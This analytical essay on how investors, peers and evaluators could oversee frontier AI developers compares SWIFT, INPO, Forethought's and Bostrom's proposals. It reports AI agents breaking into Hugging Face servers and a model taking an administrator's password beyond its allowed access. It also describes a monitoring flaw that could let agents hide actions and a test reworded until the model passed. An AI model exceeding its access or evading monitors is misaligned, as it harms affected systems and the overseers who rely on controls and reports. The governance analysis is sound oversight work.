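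When the overseers find a weakness, they recommend a change. For most of the arrangement's history they have had no power to order one, so they have relied on what central bankers call moral suasion. They have published broad expectations on matters such as security, resilience and planning, and SWIFT has to explain how far it meets them. Persuasion works better here than it might elsewhere because many of the overseers also supervise the banks that own SWIFT. If SWIFT's board ignored a recommendation, it would soon have to explain why to people with authority over its owners. The investors in an AI developer have no comparable power over the founders who control it.

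SWIFT's overseers have a mixed record. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to steal $81 million from the bank's account in New York. They had not breached SWIFT's own network, which had received much more attention than the security of customers' computers. SWIFT then introduced mandatory security rules for its customers and made them report every year on whether they complied. The overseers supported the programme, but SWIFT already had an obvious commercial reason to act, so it is hard to say how much their advice contributed.

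In an earlier and more worrying episode, SWIFT gave the US Treasury data on its customers' transactions in response to subpoenas after the attacks of September 2001. It told the overseers in 2002, but they took no action because they decided the matter lay outside their remit, which was financial stability. The public learned of it from newspapers four years later, and European privacy authorities then objected strongly. Investors who joined an advisory body to protect their money could likewise fail to act on evidence of a dangerous model unless the body's charter made safety part of their task.

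### Nuclear operators: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

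INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team combines INPO staff with engineers on loan from other operators, and it spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and checking records. Its members run similar plants, so they can recognise sloppy practice that would not appear in a written report. The company receives a confidential report and a grade, and has to say how it will fix the problems.

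Plant operators have several reasons to care about their INPO grades. INPO announces the grades at a meeting attended by all the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The federal regulator can also read the reports. The operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

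Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept in the control room. Early the following year, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its corporate management, and the president and the chief executive soon left. Peer criticism seems to have helped bring about this change only after the regulator's order had stopped the plant from running and earning money.

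American reactors became much more reliable. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and specialist companies took over many plants. Inspectors also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

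Copying INPO would be difficult for AI developers. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so a utility could let another company's engineer study its plant without risking its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great value to OpenAI, and competition law restricts what competitors may discuss. An advisory body of investors would avoid some of this rivalry, but INPO's inspections are good because members lend engineers and are inspected in return, and venture capital firms do not train frontier models that others could inspect or employ engineers who do.

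### Forethought's international project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that a group of governments jointly own the project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan is modelled on Intelsat and is much more ambitious than an advisory body. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

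The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps including Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the models. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries that provided more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors, and votes would be based on ownership shares.

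| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone and every other member would have a Banzhaf index of zero. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that the United States would not join otherwise, and that the likely alternative is American control with no foreign partners.

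Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company, limiting the values that developers train into the model, deploying the model, and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that wanted to give an advisory body consent rights could adopt this list of protected decisions with few changes.

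However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' separate agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. At the start, the founders might be the only members with votes, and the United States would pass that threshold alone with 52 of 67, or 78%. It could also do so later, because companies could buy shares but not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds. Unless the total includes shares without votes, the requirement that six founders agree is the only real check on the United States in these cases.

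In addition to voting, Forethought proposes putting half the project's data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Unlike the voting rules in Intelsat's treaty, these safeguards would still work if the United States ignored a vote.

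Forethought worries that the project would be slow and bureaucratic, that involving more countries would give spies more chances, and that a monopoly would concentrate power. It replies that a monopoly with a comfortable lead could pause when a model looked dangerous, whereas companies in a race might not be able to. Forethought would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, and accepts that AGI might then arrive sooner, though this would be a serious drawback if the safeguards did not work.

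The comparison has another problem. Intelsat's smaller founders accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to catch up technically and renegotiate from a stronger position. They did, and the American share of the votes fell to 40%. Forethought's draft also provides for new terms, no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But by then the country that controlled AGI might be too far ahead to have much reason to give anything up. Forethought acknowledges in its earlier study that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead is growing. Its allies do have one advantage they lacked in 1964, because the United States now depends on Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese chips.

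### Bostrom's open global investment

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed reaching some of the same goals through ordinary share ownership. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Each company would strengthen its governance, for example with a board that met more often and had staff to investigate problems. Its home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom sees this as a temporary arrangement for the period before superintelligence.

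His main argument is that company law and property rights already exist and investors trust them, while a new treaty organisation could take years to set up. A foreign government with a valuable stake might also be less tempted to start a reckless rival project. And either the company or its home government could stop a dangerous model, since both would have to allow it, whereas in a government project only the government could stop it.

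Bostrom admits that rich people and countries would own most of the shares, but thinks a national project would be worse. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, global wealth scores about 0.89. He calculates that an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share in it, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have none.

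That comparison is about ownership and is less reassuring about control. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, and founders might receive some of the special shares. A little over a million special shares could then outvote a billion ordinary ones. Anthropic's listing has already produced a version of this, because the founders' Class F share carries a majority of the general vote. On any matter decided by a simple majority of that vote, the other shareholders have a combined Banzhaf index of zero.

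*Open global investment comparisons and critique* sorts the objections to Bostrom's model into claims that it will not work, that it will not do enough, and that it will have bad side effects. Critics who think it will not work doubt that foreign investors would trust an American promise never to seize the company. Bostrom answers that foreign investors still buy huge amounts of American assets, and that the company could put some of its data centres abroad.

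The second complaint, that shareholders mostly want profits and a company in a race may take risks to get them, is harder to answer. Bostrom relies on the home government to forbid what is too dangerous, and points out that every other governance model also has to deal with an AI that escapes control. But if a profitable AI model mainly endangers people in other countries, the company could decide to release it and its home government could agree. Wide shareholding would help those people only if they or their governments held enough votes to change the result.

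Some critics dislike that the plan would make founders and early investors very rich for work they believe put everyone in danger. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the gains heavily without abandoning the model.

Bostrom's proposal is much closer than the other to how frontier developers already work, so it would change less. It would not give shareholders a committee in which to question the company together. A developer could add a standing advisory body fairly easily, but the model does not require one.

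### What AI companies can ask of each other now

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a consortium of frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on safety research and standards, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In its launch statement, the forum promised a charter, an executive board and an advisory board "to help guide its strategy and priorities". The advisory board's role was to advise the forum and did not include advising member companies about their own models.

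In 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from misuse, and worrying new capabilities. A member that discovers a new way around its safeguards can use the agreement to warn the others, and can reasonably hope they will do the same. Members do not appear to have a right to read one another's unpublished test results, send inspectors or vote on a release. The forum also seems to have nothing like INPO's grades or the insurer that acts on them. Its members probably have as much reason as the nuclear operators to fear a disaster at a rival, but they have not accepted the same scrutiny.

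In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software first. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of which also own Anthropic shares.

The partners appear to have no standing role in Anthropic's governance. The project, as Anthropic announced it, let them use the model and share what they learned, but gave them no committee seat, no vote and no right to a hearing before the next release. The partners learned what the model could do by using it on their own systems, which is better evidence than a presentation from the developer. But Anthropic chose to give them this access and set its purpose.

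## What members can see and check

The Glasswing partners could try the model themselves, but members of an advisory body would usually have to rely on the developer's account of what a new model does. The developer's engineers would run the safety tests, and its managers would pass on the results. Even a strong right to be consulted is of little use to members who are not told important news.

### How a failed test reaches an outsider

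Suppose a developer's engineers test whether a new model respects limits on its access. They put it in a simulated company network, give it one password, tell it to use no other, and set it the same programming task 200 times. In 12 runs, or 6%, the model finds and uses an administrator's password. The developer's limit for release is 2%, so the model fails the test.

| Reader | What the reader learns |
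|---|---|
| Test engineers | The model used the administrator's password in 12 of 200 runs |
| Head of safety | It did so in 12 runs, then in 3 of 200 after the engineers reworded the instructions |
| Executive who decides on the release | The rate is 1.5%, below the limit |
| Advisory body | The model met every condition for release |

Nobody in this example has lied, but the advisory body has no reason to ask a question.

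A report can miss important findings if the right version of a model wasn't tested. OpenAI tested near-final versions of its o1 model for severe risks, but not the final version. In NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, defended this by saying the later changes were too small to matter, but he accepted that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference.

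Tests before a release also miss models that a developer never intends to release. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were behind the attack, so OpenAI had no finding to share during that time.

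When a test produces a failure, the engineers have to decide whether to believe it, and they can soften the result at this stage. OpenAI has pointed out that the software around a model can change how well it performs, so a surprising score may well come from a fault in the test. Perhaps the first instructions were ambiguous and the 1.5% measured after rewording them is the fairer figure. But engineers who had got 1.5% the first time would probably not have reworded the instructions and tried again. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that companies in a race can easily fall into "motivated reasoning" and cut their testing short.

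Lawyers and security staff then decide what may leave the company. A full account of why the model took the password might reveal how the developer trained it, so they could cut the explanation and leave only the score. Members may also learn of a failure late. If the advisory body meets every three months, they might not hear about a failure that happens just after one meeting until the next, when the model may already be on sale.

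A member organisation can also miss important information in the papers it receives. Its representative may be a finance specialist who does not know that rewording a test can change the score, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid showing the papers to a colleague who does.

### Why investor reports do not help

Investors normally receive figures for revenue and cash, along with progress against milestones. These would look the same whether the model took the password in 6% of runs or never did. They can even improve as risk increases. A more capable model usually earns more, and a large training run that finishes on schedule counts as good news, even if the resulting model is more dangerous than the last one.

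A developer's financial accounts mostly record harm after it has cost the developer money, for example when a customer leaves or a court awards damages. A member trying to prevent harm needs to know about the risk earlier. Models that the developer uses only internally are even harder to see in the accounts, because they earn no revenue and appear, if at all, as part of computing costs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whatever the court decides, an ordinary investor report has no entry for such incidents.

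### When silence is informative

Members can sometimes learn from what the developer leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who cannot lie about information may be unable to hide bad news by withholding it, if buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose a test grades models from A to D, and members know that the developer has its grade. If the developer doesn't disclose it, they will assume an average grade, so a developer with an A would rather show it. Silence then means B, C or D, so a developer with a B does better to show its grade too. The same reasoning applies to C. Only a developer with a D stays silent, so members who hear nothing should assume the grade is a D.

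Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the developer might not have a result. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

The chance that silence about a model means a withheld failure can depend heavily on how many models developers test. Suppose that half of 1,000 models would pass a test and half would fail, and that developers announce every pass and withhold every failure. If they test 600 models, 300 pass and 300 fail. Members hear nothing about the 300 failures or the 400 untested models, so 43% of the unreported models are withheld failures. If developers test 950 models, members hear nothing about 475 failures and 50 untested models, and the share rises to 90%.

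In general, if a result exists with probability *p*, the developer holds a bad one with probability *p*/2 and says nothing with probability 1 − *p*/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that silence hides a bad result:

*p* / (2 − *p*)

The 43% should not reassure anyone, because half of the untested models would also have failed. Including those, 500 of the 700 silent cases (71%) involve a model that would fail. With 950 tests, the figure is 95%. Members should use these higher figures to decide whether to worry about a model, and the lower ones to judge whether the developer is hiding something.

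The calculation also assumes that developers announce all their good results. If they kept a third private to protect trade secrets, silence in the case of 950 tests would hide a failure only about 70% of the time. So a developer that is habitually secretive can withhold bad news more safely, even if it became secretive for innocent reasons.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and their safeguards, ran a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that a participant could leave without any announcement before approving the use of its private information. Outsiders therefore could not tell from a company's absence whether it had declined to join or had left after seeing its results. Participants could also redact or anonymise private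 information, and METR did not flag every case.

An advisory body could learn more from a missing score if it asked for a register of tests. The developer would agree in advance which tests it must run before each release and before heavy internal use. It would tell members when each test finished and on which version of the model, even if it kept the score private. *p* would then be close to 1, and a missing score would be a good reason to call a meeting. The register would also have to list repeated tests, or the developer could still report the 3 and leave out the 12 runs out of 200.

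### Evaluators inside the company

A register records that a test took place but not whether the test was any good. To judge that, members would need people who can read the code, search the records of what a model did and question the engineers. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly as much access as its staff.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why expertise matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An investor's analyst would probably have missed the gaps. Even these researchers left much of the reading to AI agents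 because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI redacted, so readers could not know whether something was missing.

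Anthropic agreed to better publication terms with METR in October 2026, and NDTV describes those terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the agreements' wording, and Apollo Research has described its own terms in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
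| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What it needs to assess four agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
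| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Apollo's four claims all concern subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

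Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which seems closer to consulting than to inspection.

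Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these terms fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions the article describes match what Apollo announced. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

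The comparison with Anthropic needs some care, because METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so its publication terms are stricter than Apollo's.

The clearest difference is in how evaluators may use what staff tell them. If an engineer at Anthropic mentioned the 12 failed runs over coffee, METR could use this as a lead, with no general requirement to get the conversation approved. If an engineer at OpenAI did the same, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. But Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers would know that OpenAI had chosen not to answer.

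Both developers choose their evaluators, who know that a developer can choose not to invite them back. METR and Redwood had a related worry, that developers might stop bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and admitted that it affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by the findings.

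Under these arrangements, investors and partners appear to get only the published report. An advisory body could ask for the fuller version and for a meeting with the evaluators without the developer present. It could also ask to approve the choice of evaluator, and separately consider who should pay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

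1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

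Reports therefore stop at the board. The accord does not require a company to publish them, carries no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. If the model that took the password belonged to a signatory, an auditor might find the original 6% and tell the directors, but Amazon or Microsoft would learn of it only if the directors chose to share it. An advisory body could get this information through a contract entitling it to whatever the board committee receives, subject to redactions.

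The accord also doesn't define "independent" or set standards for qualifications, methods or conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord but, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, which would be much harder to satisfy.

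### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Access to staff helps an evaluator only if the staff feel safe talking. On 8 October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

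OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told KJZZ that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's requests, which were to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor how models reason, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. METR declined to comment.

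*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the fullest account. In September a news site had published claims about the secret design of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages to him. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice.

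Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, repeatedly opening an executive's email through access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. It may have found serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets, or it may have used a vague rule against inconvenient employees. Either way, the dismissals can discourage other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the researchers' most practical request, which was for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety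 organisations.

An advisory body would face the same problem whenever it wanted to question an engineer. Its agreement should name the people who may receive information, the subjects staff may discuss with them and the channel staff should use. An engineer who followed these rules could cite the agreement instead of relying on a manager's memory of what was allowed.

### When members compete with the developer

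Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and Microsoft competes with OpenAI. Either could learn a lot from its competitor's detailed safety reports. An explanation of why a model hid its reasoning might describe a new training method that a rival could copy. A list of attacks that failed might save a rival months of work on its own safeguards.

The developer would probably respond to the risk of leaks by telling every member less, including those that do not compete with it. Suppose each of seven members has a 3% chance of leaking something important in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 19%, compared with about 6% for two members. A competitor has more reason than a venture fund to misuse what it learns, so giving one competitor a seat could account for most of the risk.

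Competing developers have given each other some access to their models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models in 2025. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of use, but kept access open for safety evaluation (Liberal.gr, *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*). Both arrangements concerned models that customers could already use. An advisory body would need information about models still in development, which is far more sensitive.

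The simplest remedy is to give members a summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, covering what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. Members would have learned from such a summary that the engineers reworded the instructions. But the developer still writes it, so someone else should compare it with the original. METR did this in March 2026, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its judgement of the redactions (METR, 2026). Members who cannot see the redacted material could at least learn whether an independent reader thought the redactions reasonable.

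A second possibility is that each member could name one or two people to a restricted team, who could read the full papers and would agree not to work on competing products. Developers have discussed similar precautions for evaluators, such as having employees watch them work and barring them from working inside two developers at once. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, evaluators used company devices that never left the building. These rules reduce leaks, but an engineer may not speak freely in front of an observer. The reviewers would also be unable to tell their own organisations why they were worried, and those who learned of a serious failure before the public did might have to stop trading the developer's shares.

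A shared technical secretariat would probably work better for a body that includes rivals. The body as a whole would employ a small staff with no ties to any single member. The staff would read the full test results, question the engineers and give every member the same answers. They might report that the model in the example failed at 6% and passed at 1.5% after a change to the instructions, and that their own repeat of the original test gave 5%. Google could then judge how concerned to be about Anthropic's model without seeing how Anthropic built it.

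In its four-company pilot, METR gave each company a private report and then published one report about all four. The companies approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. A secretariat for an advisory body could go further by giving members a confidential report with more detail than the public one.

A secretariat would still need the developer's cooperation to get access, and it would become a target for thieves. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The secretariat would need security close to the developer's own, which could easily cost more than the staff who read the results.

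## Why members may leave the monitoring to others

Each member would rather let the others pay for the secretariat's staff and security. If the secretariat spots a fault in time and the developer avoids a disaster, every shareholder gains, including those that paid nothing. This is free-riding, which *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a situation in which a group could efficiently produce something together, but each member has an incentive not to contribute.

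Suppose a disaster would cost a developer's shareholders $10 billion, and careful monitoring would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. On average, the monitoring saves shareholders $100 million. It costs $5 million, so for shareholders as a group it is a bargain. But a member that owns 4% of the developer receives only 4% of the gain, or $4 million, and would lose $1 million by paying for the monitoring itself. In general, a member with a share *s* of the company will monitor alone only if

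*s* × *G* > *c*

where *G* is the gain to all shareholders and *c* is the cost of monitoring. In this example the member needs a stake of more than 5%. Ten members with 4% each would gain $40 million between them, eight times the cost, yet none has a financial reason to go first.

Real members would not know these numbers. Nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a rare disaster, so a member that would rather not pay for monitoring can easily persuade itself that the gain is smaller than it is.

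### When each member could afford to act

Now suppose the monitoring costs only $2 million. Each of the ten members would gain $4 million from it, so any of them could sensibly pay alone, but each would prefer another member to do it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. If at least one member volunteers, all receive a benefit *b*, but only those who volunteer pay the cost *c*. The members decide without knowing what the others will do.

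A member does better to act if all the others are sure to wait, but better to wait if they are sure to act. So if all the members behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to act with some probability.

Let *q* be the chance that a given member does nothing. A member who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one who waits gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 members all wait too. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others wait, *q* to the power *n* − 1, equals *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is therefore (*c*/*b*) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

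Here *c*/*b* is one half. With two members, each acts half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25%. With ten members, each acts only about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 46%, even though any one of them could solve the problem.

Members lose much of the possible gain when they don't share the cost of monitoring. In the ten-member case, each member expects to gain $2 million, the same as if it did the whole job itself. If the members split the $2 million cost, each would gain $3.8 million.

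An advisory body should do better than the formula predicts because its members can talk. Diekmann found that the game has a clear rational answer only when the players can communicate freely. In experiments, people also volunteer more often than the formula predicts. The members would also differ from one another, and Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that unequal groups can escape the problem, presumably because everyone can see who ought to act. The formula is probably most relevant to a body of similar venture funds, and to tasks that nobody has assigned. For example, if ten members receive the same 200-page safety report and nobody is assigned the appendix, each can assume that another member's engineer has read it.

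### Harm that falls on outsiders

Even if the members cooperated perfectly, a second problem would remain. Suppose more thorough monitoring costs $50 million. It still saves shareholders $100 million on average, and saves the public $1 billion, because the disaster would mostly hurt people who own no shares. The ten members together would gain $40 million, which is less than the monitoring costs, so they would decline to pay for it.

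| Who pays | The most it would be worth spending |
|---|---|
| One member with 4% | $4 million |
| All ten members | $40 million |
| All the developer's shareholders | $100 million |
| Shareholders and the public together | $1.1 billion |

If members cooperate, the limit rises from the figure in the first row to the figure in the second. If the developer paid for the monitoring itself, the limit would rise to the figure in the third row, because the cost would fall on all its shareholders. If the monitoring cost $150 million, no arrangement among shareholders would make it profitable for them, although the total benefit to everyone affected would be more than seven times the cost.

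Lawsuits can narrow this gap. If courts made the developer pay for half the harm to the public, monitoring would save its shareholders another $500 million, and the ten members' gain would rise to $240 million. But shareholders ordinarily can't lose more than their shares are worth. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.4 trillion, a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did $1.4 trillion, so this incentive is weakest for the largest risks.

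### Why a large owner might act anyway

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually provide too little of anything their members share. A group can avoid this if one member gains enough to pay the full cost itself, though the smaller members then benefit without paying their share. In the $5 million example, Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic would bring it $14.6 million and Google's 13.4% stake would bring it $13.4 million, so either could profitably do the work alone.

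Takeovers once seemed to offer companies another protection, since somebody would buy a badly run firm and fix it. Grossman and Hart (1980) showed in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* why this may fail.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and better managers would make it worth $120 billion. A buyer offers $110 billion. Each small shareholder expects that shares the buyer would purchase for $110 will be worth $120 if the bid succeeds, so it refuses to sell them for less than $120. The buyer must then pay the full $120 billion and has no gain left to cover its costs.

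Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, argued that a shareholder who already owns a large minority stake can partly solve this problem. An owner with 10% would make $2 billion on its existing shares even if it paid full price for the rest. Nobody can take over Anthropic this way, because the founders' share decides the general vote, so a large owner there can only watch and persuade.

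Suppose a further $5 million of monitoring would save shareholders another $30 million. Amazon would gain only $4.4 million of that, so it would not pay for this second step. Amazon also has less reason to monitor at all if it doubts that Anthropic will act on its findings. Zeckhauser and Pound point out in *Are Large Shareholders Effective Monitors?* that small holders may lack the power to change a company even when they would gain enough to justify studying it. Amazon is large but has no general vote, so it faces a similar difficulty. If Anthropic ignored its findings two times out of three, Amazon's expected gain from the first step would fall to about $4.9 million, just below the cost.

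A large stake is also risky to hold. An investor that sold most of its shares to spread its risk could drop below the 5% stake at which monitoring pays. Admati, Pfleiderer and Zechner (1994), in *Large Shareholder Activism, Risk Sharing, and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found that some monitoring can continue despite this incentive to sell, though investors may end up sharing risk badly.

Members that sell to Anthropic may care more about those sales than about the value of their shares. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If monitoring led Anthropic to buy 1% less computing, a supplier with a third of that business and a 20% profit margin would lose about $47 million, more than three times what Amazon would gain on its shares in the example.

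Venture funds have the opposite problem, because the managers who would do the monitoring keep little of the gain. Menlo Ventures' stake of roughly 1% would gain $1 million. If the firm's managers receive 20% of the fund's profits, they would keep $200,000 of that.

Before Anthropic's listing, Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers, but few of their questions concerned its unusual governance, according to DT Next. This is one man's experience, and the callers may have asked lawyers about governance instead, or seen no point in studying rules they could not change. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital told the newspaper that investors felt they had to own the stock and were asking only about the price.

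### What happened when investors acted together

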